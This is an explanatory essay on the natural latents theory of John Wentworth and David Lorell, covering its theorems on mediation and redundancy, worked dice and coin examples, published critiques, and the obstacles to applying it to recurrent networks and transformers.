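# Natural latents and trained neural networks: the gap between the theorems and learned representations

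## What natural latents are and what the theorems guarantee

A natural latent is a hidden variable in a probabilistic model that meets two conditions. Given its value, the parts of the data provide no further information about each other, and any one part is enough to determine that value. The usual example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Two well-separated portions of the gas are almost independent once the temperature is known, and measuring either portion reveals it. Natural latents are of interest because of a theorem about translating between models. If two models make the same predictions and one contains a natural latent, then the other model's hidden variables must determine that latent, provided they account for how the parts of the data depend on each other.

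The theory first appeared in an online post, *Natural Latents*, in December 2023. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) gave it a cleaner form in a paper with the same title. They start from the difficulty, which they credit to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structures. Models that agree about the data are therefore guaranteed to share concepts only if some further condition holds.

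### Two agents and one set of predictions

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models assign probabilities to the same observables, X₁ and X₂, and each uses its own latent variables to explain them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a May 2024 post, gives an example. Alice models a long string of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. X₁ is the first hundred numbers and X₂ is the next hundred. Alice's latent, A, is the bias of the die. Bob's latent, B, is some pattern of activity inside his network.

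Alice wants A to be a function of B, so that anyone who knows B can compute A. Since she cannot see into Bob's model, she wants this to hold for every B he might have. Some limits on Bob are unavoidable, and Wentworth and Lorell impose two. His model must assign the same probabilities to the observables as hers (agreement on observables), and B must account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. The agents must also agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂, but they may disagree about everything else in the world.

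The 2023 post defines a latent variable Λ by its conditional distribution P[Λ | X], a rule for drawing a value of Λ given the observables X. For the die, the rule takes a set of rolls and returns the probabilities of the possible biases given those rolls. The variable doesn't have to be deep or even hidden, so X₁ by itself counts as a latent, a technicality that becomes important later.

### Measuring information

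All the errors in the theory come in units of information. The basic quantity is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the value of a variable Y:

H(Y) = −Σ P[y] log₂ P[y]

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X), is the average number of bits still missing after one learns X, and it is zero exactly when X determines Y. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

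For example, suppose half the dice in a bag are fair and half always land on six. Someone draws a die and rolls it repeatedly. Before the first roll, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind of die it is. Any first roll other than six shows that the die is fair. A six raises the probability that it is loaded to 6/7, which leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty. Averaged over the possible outcomes, about 0.35 bits of uncertainty remain after one roll.

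Mutual information is the reduction in one variable's entropy that comes from learning another:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Two rolls of the die from the bag share about 0.40 bits of information, because a six on the first makes a six on the second more likely. The conditional mutual information, I(Y; Z | W) = H(Y | W) − H(Y | Z, W), is the information Y and Z still share once we know W. The two rolls share no information once we know the sort of die.

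The third quantity, KL divergence, is the expected extra code length one pays for using a distribution Q when the true distribution is P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P[y] log₂ (P[y] / Q[y])

Recording tosses of a fair coin with a code designed for a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time wastes an average of about 0.74 bits per toss, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of Y and Z and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so failures of independence and failures of determination can be added together.

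### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent given Λ:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

The approximation error is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one this equation gives. With two observables, it equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information they still share once Λ is known. The rolls of a die are independent given its bias, so the bias mediates between them with zero error.

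A latent Λ is redundant over the observables X₁ and X₂ if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Approximate redundancy means that H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most some small ε. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bicycle. If every small patch of the bicycle shows the bicycle's colour, then the colour is redundant over the patches.

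A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. In the bag of dice, the type of die satisfies mediation exactly but satisfies redundancy poorly over single rolls, with an error of 0.35 bits. Chunking, which groups many observables into a few large ones, reduces this error without changing the dice. If X₁ is the first five rolls and X₂ the next five, a chunk leaves the type of die uncertain only when all five rolls are sixes, which happens with a fair die once in 7,776 attempts on average. The redundancy error falls to about 0.0009 bits, so the type of die is then a natural latent to a very good approximation.

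In the gas example, temperature satisfies both conditions, but other variables satisfy only one. Whether the temperature exceeds 50°C is redundant, because it can be determined from either portion of gas. It does not mediate, because two portions known only to be above 50°C still have their exact temperature in common. The temperature together with the result of an unrelated die roll does mediate, but it is not redundant, because no measurement of the gas reveals the die roll. A mediator must include everything the observables share and may include more, while a redundant variable may include only what they share but need not include all of it.

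### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem connects two latents that may come from different models. Let M be any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂, with error ε_med, and let R be any variable that is redundant over them, with error ε_red for each observable. Then M determines R, up to

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The 2023 post gives the intuition by comparing M to a pipe between X₁ and X₂, the only route by which information about one can reach the other. If R is present in full at both ends, it must have passed through the pipe, so it can be recovered from M.

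Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. They use what they call the Dangly Bit Lemma. If a diagram that includes a variable X holds to within ε′ bits, and X determines Y to within ε bits, then adding a copy of Y connected only to X gives a diagram that holds to within ε + ε′ bits. The added error is the information that Y shares with the rest of the diagram beyond what X accounts for. This is at most H(Y | X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

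The proof for two observables uses this lemma twice and makes one deletion. The July 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* also walks through this proof.

1. Start from the mediation diagram X₁ ← M → X₂, which holds to within ε_med.
2. Hang a copy of R on X₁. The error rises by at most ε_red.
3. Hang another copy of R on X₂, again at a cost of at most ε_red. The diagram is now R ← X₁ ← M → X₂ → R.
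4. Delete X₁ and X₂. Ignoring variables cannot increase a KL divergence, so the remaining diagram, R ← M → R, holds to within ε_med + 2ε_red.

The last diagram has the same variable, R, at both ends. It means that two copies of R are independent given M. Since the copies are always equal, this can hold only if M fully determines R. The diagram's error is exactly H(R | M).

The same bound follows from ordinary entropies in two lines:

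H(R | M) ≤ H(R | X₁) + I(R; X₁ | M)

I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ H(R | X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | M)

In the first line, whatever M leaves unknown about R is either also unknown given X₁ or something X₁ could add to M. In the second, any information that X₁ and R share beyond M is either also shared with X₂ or part of what X₂ leaves unknown about R. Substituting the second line into the first gives the theorem, with the two redundancy errors kept separate.

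In this form, each term on the right of the bound involves the observables and either M or R, but never both M and R. Alice's and Bob's latents belong to separate models, which may not specify how the latents vary jointly given the observables. The theorem holds whichever joint distribution one assumes.

The result also holds for any number of observables, although the paper's error bound worsens as the number grows. Any other mediator therefore determines a natural latent, which makes the natural latent the smallest mediator. It also determines any other redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so up to the errors they are the same variable under different labels.

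### The looser kind of natural latent

Redundancy as defined above gives deterministic natural latents, in which each observable fixes the value. The 2023 post worked with a weaker condition, under which each observable only has to give the same information about the latent as both together:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

Natural latents of this looser kind are called stochastic. A stochastic natural latent is still one after the result of an irrelevant coin toss is added to it. Adding the toss to a deterministic natural latent makes it no longer deterministic, because the toss contributes a full bit of information that cannot be determined from either observable.

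The theorem for stochastic latents needs the extra assumption that the two latents have no connection except through the observables. Without it, one latent might contain a random bit and the other might combine that same bit with part of the data, and the pipe argument would fail. Resampling satisfies the assumption by replacing the latent's original value with a fresh draw from P[Λ | X], which preserves its relation to the observables and removes every other dependence. Even then, the conclusion is weaker than in the deterministic case. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* says that Alice's latent becomes a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning that one can compute it from his latent plus some independent noise. The 2025 paper uses the deterministic definition throughout, and "natural latent" without qualification means the deterministic kind.

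### When Alice can count on a translation

Alice's and Bob's models agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and each model's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in that model. By the translatability theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent A is a function of Bob's latent B, for every B he might have, if and only if A is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows from the previous theorem. Because A is redundant and B mediates, B determines A. In the bag of dice example with five rolls in each chunk, suppose A is the sort of die. Bob's variable can have any size and form, but if it mediates exactly, it leaves at most 0.0018 bits of uncertainty about which sort of die produced the rolls.

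The "only if" half uses the technicality about what counts as a latent. X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once X₁ is known, it has no remaining variation that could correlate with X₂. So Bob can choose B = X₁, and if Alice's guarantee covers every permitted choice, X₁ alone must determine A. Bob can also choose B = X₂, so X₂ alone must determine A too. Together, these two conditions define redundancy. Alice's latent also mediates by assumption, so it is natural. Without that assumption, a constant would trivially satisfy the guarantee, since it is a function of any latent Bob could choose.

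*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls this converse the main argument for choosing these two conditions over others. The converse shows that the conditions are necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible Bob. Translation may still work for a particular Bob whose latents happen to resemble Alice's, even if there is no natural latent. A real network is one particular Bob, and hardly anyone would expect a trained network's only mediator to be a verbatim copy of half its data. So without a natural latent, translation is not guaranteed, but it may still be possible.

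Both halves of the theorem tolerate error in the two naturality conditions. However, the theorem also assumes that the two models have the same probabilities for the observables X₁ and X₂, and small differences between the models' probabilities can in some cases cause large failures.

### The coin example

Wentworth and Lorell calculate a numerical result for one example. Carol has a coin and initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which for a coin is the majority result. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

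Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches, let M be the coin's bias, and let R be the median of the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. R is computed from X₁, so X₁ determines it exactly. X₂ determines R only approximately, because the two batches occasionally have different majorities. Wentworth and Lorell sum over all 1001² possible pairs of head counts and find H(R | X₂) ≈ 0.058 bits. As a sanity check, they note that a thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only when the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6 percent of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly 1 bit.

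The theorem gives an upper bound of 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, on the uncertainty remaining about the median of the first batch once the bias of the coin is known. The factor of two simplifies the bound but loosens it here, since one of the redundancy errors is zero. Keeping the two errors separate gives 0 + 0 + 0.058, an improvement left as an exercise in the paper. We can also calculate H(R | M) directly, which is seldom possible outside toy problems. A normal approximation gives about 0.04 bits, so the general bound is loose by a factor of three.

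*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* warns that low conditional entropy may or may not imply other senses of "determined", such as the existence of a function that gives the right answer with high probability. For a yes-or-no variable it does, because the probability that the best guess is wrong is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. At 0.12 bits, somebody who knew Carol's bias and guessed the majority would be wrong no more than 6 percent of the time, and the actual error rate is a little over 1 percent.

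The example illustrates the theorem about mediators and redundant variables but does not supply a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits (again by a normal approximation), and the median accounts for only one of them, so it is far from mediating. The exact bias mediates, but no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. Rounding the bias into ten equal bands is a compromise. Either batch then identifies the band with an error of about 0.3 bits, but the batches still share about 1 bit given the band. Finer bands improve mediation but make redundancy worse. Wentworth and Lorell call the bias of a repeatedly rolled die an approximate natural latent, and the July 2024 post adds the qualification "to reasonable precision". For a continuous quantity like this, the errors are small compared with the total information shared, but more flips do not drive them to zero. With only two possible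 dice in the bag, the errors almost vanish.

### Why anyone wants this for neural networks

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets the constants in these operations, called weights, by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the network's predictions on examples. For any input, each unit in the network outputs a number, its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and a layer's activations together form its representation of the input, which in a large model is a list of thousands of numbers. Nobody decides in advance what those numbers should stand for. A language model may predict text about as well as a well-read person would, but it is an open question whether anything in its representations corresponds to what that person means by "tree" or "honest".

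*Why Care About Natural Latents?* uses Alice's die and Bob's network to show what a guarantee would let a researcher conclude. If she finds activations in the network that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must encode the bias of the die, perhaps along with other things. If she finds activations that she can estimate from either hundred alone, they must contain only information that is also in the bias, but they might contain just part of it, such as how often the die shows a one or a two. If the same activations pass both tests, they contain the same information as the bias. She would know this without having reverse-engineered the network, and the argument would also apply to any other network that made the same predictions and passed the same tests.

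The post argues that most of the value of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, comes from matching a network's internals to things in the world that people have concepts for, which reducing the network to a simpler equivalent circuit does not do. Similarly, it argues that human values concern things like friends and trees, which are latent variables in people's own models of the world, so an AI system needs a way to locate the same variables in its model to act on those values.

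Critics object that every example so far has a handful of variables whose probabilities someone could write down. A trained network has high-dimensional representations and no list of its latents, and nobody has shown that mediation and redundancy hold there with errors small enough for the bounds to be informative. Until someone does, the critics argue, the theorems describe what would follow if networks contained natural latents but give no reason to think that they do.

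## What critics ask of the theory and what its authors claim for it

People who argue about whether natural latents "work" may be applying very different tests. They may be asking whether the theorems are correct, whether the theorems explain why separately trained networks learn similar concepts (to the extent that they do), or whether the theory provides a tool for finding a given concept in a given network. The theory could pass the first test and fail the other two. In the two most detailed critiques, the critics accept most of the mathematics or expect that someone could repair it. They mainly object to how far it falls short of what Wentworth hoped to do with it.

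### The theorems the critics examined

Both critiques date from 2023 and concern work that came before natural latents. In that work, Wentworth was trying to support his natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that small high-level summaries describe much of the world well and that many different minds learn to use the same summaries. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner split the hypothesis into nine smaller claims and checked which of them the theorems supported. They also wrote full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had only sketched.

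One of these, the telephone theorem, describes how information passes along a chain of variables, each of which depends only on the one before. The amount of information can never increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. Wentworth concluded that in the long run information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Suppose a line of people pass on a yes-or-no message, and each person flips the answer 1 percent of the time. In the limit the message is completely lost, but 0.56 bits of it remain after ten people and 0.013 bits after a hundred. The theorem does not describe these intermediate amounts. Lang, Chan and Jenner objected that most interesting concepts belong to this middle range. The speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information long before it reaches another galaxy.

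Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does theoretical work on AI alignment, found a similar problem in a theorem about resampling. The procedure picks one observable at random, redraws it from its conditional distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times. Any information about the starting values that survives must have been present in more than one place. Wentworth claimed that, given this surviving information, observables far enough along any sequence provide almost no further information about the rest of the system. When Soares pressed him on the details, the theorem turned out to need infinitely many observables. Soares also constructed a case in which the answer for an infinite system was not the limit of the answers for increasingly large finite ones. He didn't doubt that the theorem was true, but he could not see how it could explain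 a concept like "window" when there are only finitely many windows.

The bag of dice, with two batches of five rolls as the observables, shows how resampling fails in a finite case. If both batches are all sixes, redrawing one of them produces a number other than six about once in 7,800 attempts, because the other batch could have come from a fair die. Over enough redraws, the batches change from all sixes to ordinary rolls and back again, until the result no longer depends on the starting rolls. By the resampling definition, the two batches therefore share no information, although either one reveals the type of die almost perfectly. The natural latent conditions avoid this problem because they involve no repeated redrawing.

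Soares's other mathematical objection was to Wentworth's generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics. Roughly, the generalisation says that if a short summary of the data contains all the data's information about some parameters, then most of the distribution has a simple form. Soares argued that assuming the short summary exists is close to assuming the conclusion, because its existence is what needs explaining. Having few parameters does not guarantee such a summary. For example, the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, but no summary of fixed length can hold all the information about it as the sample grows. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he had kept confusing the parameters with the summary. He had also hoped to connect the theorem to redundant information, but Lang,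 Chan and Jenner report that his proof was wrong and that he thought there was an 80 percent chance that the whole statement was false.

### What Wentworth conceded

The sharpest disagreement was over Wentworth's claim that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can represent the information relevant far away. He called this "basically proven", while noting that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Lang, Chan and Jenner pointed out that the dimension was the whole content of the claim. They also found no theorem showing that different learning systems converge on the same abstractions, or that these abstractions form a roughly discrete set instead of blending into one another. They thought that experiments might settle such claims better than proofs, and complained that readers could easily mistake the existing theorems for evidence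 of them.

In his reply, Wentworth accepted most of this. He said he had been overexcited about the low-dimensional summaries and made too strong a claim. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume that exact constraints between parts of a system would be low-dimensional, which he now thought was arguably false in general. He agreed that the theory had to handle finite cases, and said he had left his proofs as sketches because he did not yet know the right way to do that. Commenting on Soares's review, he added that the two had talked when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was unusually high.

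Wentworth conceded less about experiments. Lang, Chan and Jenner worried that nobody had run a major test of the hypothesis almost two years after he announced a project to test it. He replied that he had run small experiments and would run more when they taught him something, but that he was trying to find the right answers quickly, and results that would convince outsiders could wait. That is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, but it gives outsiders little reason to share his confidence.

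### What natural latents changed

In his 2024 research plan, *The Plan*, Wentworth describes approximation as the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics and says that natural latents "basically solved" it. He is right about mediation and redundancy, since the central theorem involves no infinite limit and its bound includes the errors in both. The problem remains for agreement on observables, as he acknowledges. Wentworth and Lorell also gave a full proof, which answers the complaint about proof sketches.

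The theorems still put no limit on the size of a natural latent. If X₁ and X₂ are identical copies of a million random bits, the full million-bit string is an exact natural latent, because it mediates between them and either copy determines it. Whether the natural latents of real systems are small enough to be useful is an empirical question, as Lang, Chan and Jenner said of the earlier definitions.

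Natural latents give a partial answer on discreteness. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so there can't be a continuous range of them containing different information. But if a gear's speed and temperature can both be read from any part of it, the natural latent is the pair. The theorem gives no reason to describe that pair as a speed and a temperature rather than as their product and ratio, which contain the same information. Wentworth says in the 2025 edition of *The Plan* that the conditions can "to some extent" pick out particular components, by looking for parts of a summary that are natural over different chunks of the system. An electronic circuit might separate into wires and transistors in this way.

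The objection that matters most for neural networks is that conditional entropy ignores how hard it is to compute one variable from another. Lang, Chan and Jenner imagine scrambling a variable with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version still determines the original, so the conditional entropy is zero, but nobody can recover the original from it. Alice's guarantee has the same weakness, because Bob's activations may determine the bias of her die even if there is no feasible way to read it off. Wentworth agreed with this criticism completely in 2023 and said it had become his main focus. In his 2025 plan he still writes that natural latents offer much less guidance on how to represent information than on which information to pass around.

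Soares's question about short summaries also remains in a new form, because the theorem assumes redundancy without showing when it holds. Lang, Chan and Jenner's objection that the definitions depend on the choice of variables still applies, since Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide up the data.

### Explaining what networks learn

Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to predict some observables from others through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that cannot rely on any single input should tend to track it. They offer this as intuition, without a theorem. How far the intuition applies to a network depends on whether training pushes the network to discard everything else.

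A commenter on the 2023 critique argued that the theory needs to engage with learning theory, the study of how much data and computation it takes to learn something. A network may fail to learn a latent even when the data contain the information needed to find it. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are long strings of random bits, except that the number of ones at certain secret positions is either even in both strings or odd in both. Whether that number is even or odd is an exact one-bit natural latent. Finding a rule of this kind is a standard example of a problem on which ordinary training takes exponentially many steps, because getting some of the positions right doesn't help find the others. A network that never found the rule would not contradict the theorem, because its slightly wrong predictions would mean it didn't agree with Alice about the observables.

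A reader of the 2025 plan estimated, without working it out rigorously, that training time grows exponentially with the number of parts a network must get in place before any of them is useful. For a mechanism with a thousand parts that are useless until all are in place, that number is a thousand, but it falls to fifty or fewer if the network can learn the mechanism in useful pieces of at most fifty parts. If the estimate is roughly right, the order in which a network can learn things helps determine which latents it ends up with.

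It is also unclear how much convergence there is to explain. Lang, Chan and Jenner cite findings that different image networks often develop similar circuits and representations. But they also cite work in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a simple algebraic task.

Wentworth's position is now close to his critics' on this point. In his 2025 plan, he calls natural latents a "foothold", and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He separates the study of physical systems, which led to natural latents, from the study of how trained networks come to represent those systems. He describes the study of trained networks as wide open and says that natural latents might be relevant to it but do not address the core question.

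### Why Wentworth does not apply the theory to language models

One critic wanted the work to identify which abstractions the language models GPT-2 or LLaMA were using. Wentworth has long been behind his own schedule for practical results. In 2021 he was repeatedly optimistic about running experiments soon. In *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) he wrote that theory was moving faster than he had expected and practice slower. He called this a potential warning sign that the theory was losing touch with reality, though he was not yet very worried. An attempt to build an image editor on natural latents, in late 2023 and early 2024, did not work very well.

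In September 2025 a reader of the new paper asked Wentworth how it might lead to applications in AI safety. He replied that anyone trying to apply the results directly to large language models was probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and intelligence. He planned to work out the core of a theory of agency first and then put it into practice. AI systems might speed up the research at some point, but he said this made almost no difference to what he should do now.

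Wentworth explained his view of language models in *The Plan* (2024) and the discussion below it. He wants to understand patterns in the physical world, and text is already a product of human abstraction. A researcher who finds a statistical relationship between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model still has to work out what it means for actual humans and dogs. With an image generator, she has to start from pixels, which have a simpler relationship to physical things. One reader objected that an image is a messy grid of coloured dots, while a sentence names the chair directly. Wentworth answered that the step from raw data to "chair" is one of the main things interpretability researchers need to understand. Another reader expected networks to learn by much the same rules from text and images, so the choice between them would hardly matter for most current research.

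Wentworth's argument is about which latents are worth finding, but the theorems apply to any observables with a joint probability distribution, including two halves of a text. So a researcher could test mediation and redundancy in a language model to find out whether it has a natural latent over the text, regardless of what that reveals about the physical world.

Putting theory first is risky. A reader of the 2024 plan worried that getting good results for deep learning would be most of the difficulty, in which case more theory about other settings would not be much progress. Wentworth said he tended to have the opposite worry, that findings about today's networks may not be relevant to future ones. If he is right, the lack of a working tool is weak evidence about the theory's eventual value.

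## Choosing the variables and the latent in a network

The theorems don't specify which parts of a network or its data to use as X₁, X₂ and the latent. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observables as separated in time or space, though the mathematics doesn't require this. Anyone testing a trained network has to choose the variables and the latent, and decide where the probabilities come from. A language model assigns probabilities to text, so the tester can use the model's own distribution, but an image classifier assigns probabilities only to labels, so the probabilities of the pixels have to come from the data.

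### Candidates for the observables

The simplest choice is to split a single input. Let X₁ be the left third of a photograph and X₂ the right third, leaving out the middle because adjacent pixels share edges and textures that have little to do with the objects in the picture. The latent is a set of activations the network computes from the photograph. Redundancy means that either third alone is enough to predict those activations. Mediation means that once the activations are known, the left third doesn't help predict the right. Activations that met both conditions would contain exactly the information the two thirds share.

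The two ends of a photograph of a dog would usually have several things in common, such as the dog's breed and colour, the lighting and the camera. "Dog" is redundant over the two ends but does not mediate between them, so a success would show only that the activations determine "dog" along with the other things the ends share. Mediation can also fail because the activations contain too much information. If an activation records whether the two ends are equally bright, then anyone who knows its value can infer something about the brightness of one end from the other, even if the two were originally independent.

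If the latent is the general concept of a dog, each observable has to be a collection of dogs. A single dog may be atypical, for example by having three legs, but two random sets of a thousand photographs give nearly the same information about what dogs are like. A network that processes one photograph at a time has no activation that depends on a thousand of them, so this latent would have to be in the weights. A researcher could train two copies of the network on separate sets and look for properties of the weights that are the same in both (redundancy). She would then check whether those properties account for everything one set reveals about the other (mediation). If they do, she would have separated what the networks learned about dogs in general from what they learned about particular dogs.

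This procedure looks circular, because somebody has to know what a dog is before collecting the sets. The theory's proponents reply that clustering algorithms deal with the same circularity. Such an algorithm alternates between assigning examples to clusters and re-estimating what each cluster has in common, until neither changes. It typically has only a few possible end points. They also expect the dog cluster to come out much the same whether one clusters by genome, fur or bark.

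The observables could also be inside the network, with X₁ as the activations of half the units in a layer and X₂ as those of the other half. Redundancy then means that the latent can be read from either half, and mediation means that the halves share no other information. Finding such a latent would show which information the layer holds in both halves. Alice's guarantee would not apply directly, because it covers two models that predict the same observables, and no person has a model that predicts the activations of individual units.

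### A recurrent network, worked through

For a language model, the most natural choice is to split a text into its beginning, X₁, and its continuation, X₂, because the model predicts continuations. In a recurrent network, one of the two conditions then holds automatically. The network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called its state. After each word, it computes a new state from the old state and the word, then computes the probabilities of the next word from the new state alone.

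Suppose such a network has read X₁ and is writing X₂ itself.

1. After the last word of X₁, the network is in state S. Since S is a function of X₁, H(S | X₁) = 0.
2. The probabilities of the first word of X₂ depend only on S.
3. That word and S together fix the next state, so the probabilities of the second word depend only on S and the first word, and so on to the end.
4. Multiplying these probabilities gives P[X₂ | X₁] = P[X₂ | S], and therefore I(X₁; X₂ | S) = 0.

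This is mediation with zero error, and it follows from the network's design without any measurement. However, it holds only for text the network writes. A novel written by a person may end by repeating its opening sentence, and if the network's state no longer contains that sentence, the state can't account for the dependence between the opening and the ending.

Redundancy over X₁ also comes free, from step 1. The open question is redundancy over X₂, or how much of the state one could reconstruct from the continuation alone. Because S contains everything in X₁ that bears on X₂, the state and the continuation share exactly as much information as the beginning and the continuation do. The redundancy error is therefore

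H(S | X₂) = H(S) − I(X₁; X₂)

In words, it is the information in the state minus the information that the two parts of the text share.

This quantity is already known as "crypticity" in the study of random processes. Crutchfield, Ellison and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation*, analysed how an observer comes to know the hidden state of a process by watching its output. *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?* (2011) describes crypticity as the information in a process's best predictive state minus the information that its past and future share. This is information that the process needs for prediction now but must erase later. Neither work is about natural latents, but crypticity equals the redundancy error for a recurrent network with the smallest possible state and an unlimited continuation.

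In the bag of dice example, if a network has read five rolls and has to predict the next five, its state only needs to record whether all the rolls so far were sixes. That is about 1 bit of information, and the next five rolls reveal it with an error of about 0.0018 bits, so the state is a natural latent to a very good approximation.

A different sequence gives a large error. Suppose a text consists of the letters a and b. After an a, either letter is equally likely, and after a b, the next letter is always a. The state needs to record only whether the last letter was b, which happens a third of the time, so it contains 0.92 bits. If the continuation begins with b, the last letter must have been a. If it begins with a, which happens two thirds of the time, the last letter is equally likely to have been a or b. Reading further doesn't help, because what follows that a doesn't depend on what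 came before it. The redundancy error is therefore 0.67 of the state's 0.92 bits, even though no smaller state would predict as well.

Using a short continuation can also make redundancy seem lower than it is. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) identifies finite-state processes in which information about the state is spread over arbitrarily long stretches of output.

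The state of a trained network probably also contains details of the beginning that never affect the continuation, and every bit of them adds to the error. If a state held 300 bits about the beginning and the two parts of the text shared 40, it would miss redundancy by 260 bits. The central theorem still gives a one-sided result. Let R be any feature of the text that the beginning determines, such as which language it is in. Since mediation is exact,

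H(R | S) ≤ H(R | X₂)

If 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the language remain given the continuation, at most 0.01 bits remain given the state. This holds for a recurrent language model of any size generating its own text, and establishing it doesn't require looking inside the network. The result is hardly surprising, since a network could not keep writing in French if nothing in its state distinguished French from English.

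To find a natural latent, a researcher would look for a function of the state that leaves out whatever can't be inferred from the continuation but still mediates. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a Markov chain, suggests when such a function might exist. In a Markov chain, each state depends only on the one before. If, over some number of steps, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest loses all trace of its starting value, they expect the conserved component to be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the last.

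A recurrent network generating its own text produces a chain of this kind. After a thousand words, the text would probably still be in the same language, but the grammar of the original sentence would no longer affect what the network writes. But much of a text's content changes gradually. A story's plot, for example, is neither fully conserved nor fully lost after a thousand words, and the chain provides no natural latent for such information.

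### Transformers and functions that nobody can compute

Most large language models are transformers, which don't compress the text into a state of fixed size. A transformer stores a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, and can use all of them to predict the next token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) represents the last layer's numbers for a text of T tokens as a table with T rows, so the table grows with the text. Together, the numbers stored for the beginning of a text mediate between the beginning and the continuation, for the same reason as a recurrent state does. But they include a code for each token, so they amount to a copy of X₁ with additions. A transformer therefore has, by design, a mediator much like the one Bob uses in the proof of the converse, where he chooses X₁ as his latent, although it may have smaller mediators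 too.

Even the last row of the table is enough to identify the whole text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that, with probability one, no two prompts produce the same final-layer numbers at the last token. For any two prompts, the distance between these numbers is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the network's weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights that random initialization has probability zero of picking. It can't be zero everywhere, because some weights give the two prompts different results. They then show that no finite number of ordinary training steps moves the weights into that set.

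Billions of comparisons across six models found no two prompts with the same result. The proof doesn't cover deliberate rounding of the numbers, which could give different prompts the same result. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's output, in which the next-token probabilities are enough to identify the prompt.

If a layer preserves the whole input, every function of the input is a function of that layer. This includes whether the text has an even number of e's, and scrambled variables like the one Lang, Chan and Jenner imagined. If a prompt contains a public encryption key and a message encrypted with it, the layer determines the message, although nobody without the private key could work it out in practice.

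The message can even be an exact natural latent. Let X₁ contain a public key and the message encrypted with it, and let X₂ contain an unrelated public key and the same message encrypted with that key. Each observable determines the message, and the two are independent given the message. A layer that preserves X₁ mediates between them, so the theorem correctly implies that the layer determines the message, but this doesn't mean the network has decoded it.

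Nikolaou and colleagues also give a less contrived example of numbers that determine something without making it readable. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from a layer's numbers at every position. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the numbers at the first position, then does the same for each later token in turn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 20-token prompt, this takes at most a million trials. The numbers at the last position alone also determine the prompt, but trying every possible prompt against them would take about 10⁹⁴ trials. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

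The theorem doesn't locate a latent within a layer either. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* discusses activations along certain directions, but a latent can have low conditional entropy given a layer's activations without being encoded in a single direction or unit. For example, a network could record one bit by whether two units agree, where each unit is independently on half the time. The two units together determine the bit, but neither alone gives any information about it, and no cutoff on a weighted sum of the two would always give the right answer.

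Splitting a layer into two groups of units can make both conditions trivial to satisfy. If each group identifies the input, then the input is an exact natural latent over the two groups. Either group determines the input, and the groups are independent given the input because it fixes both of them. A researcher could therefore confirm both conditions and learn only that the layer preserves the input.

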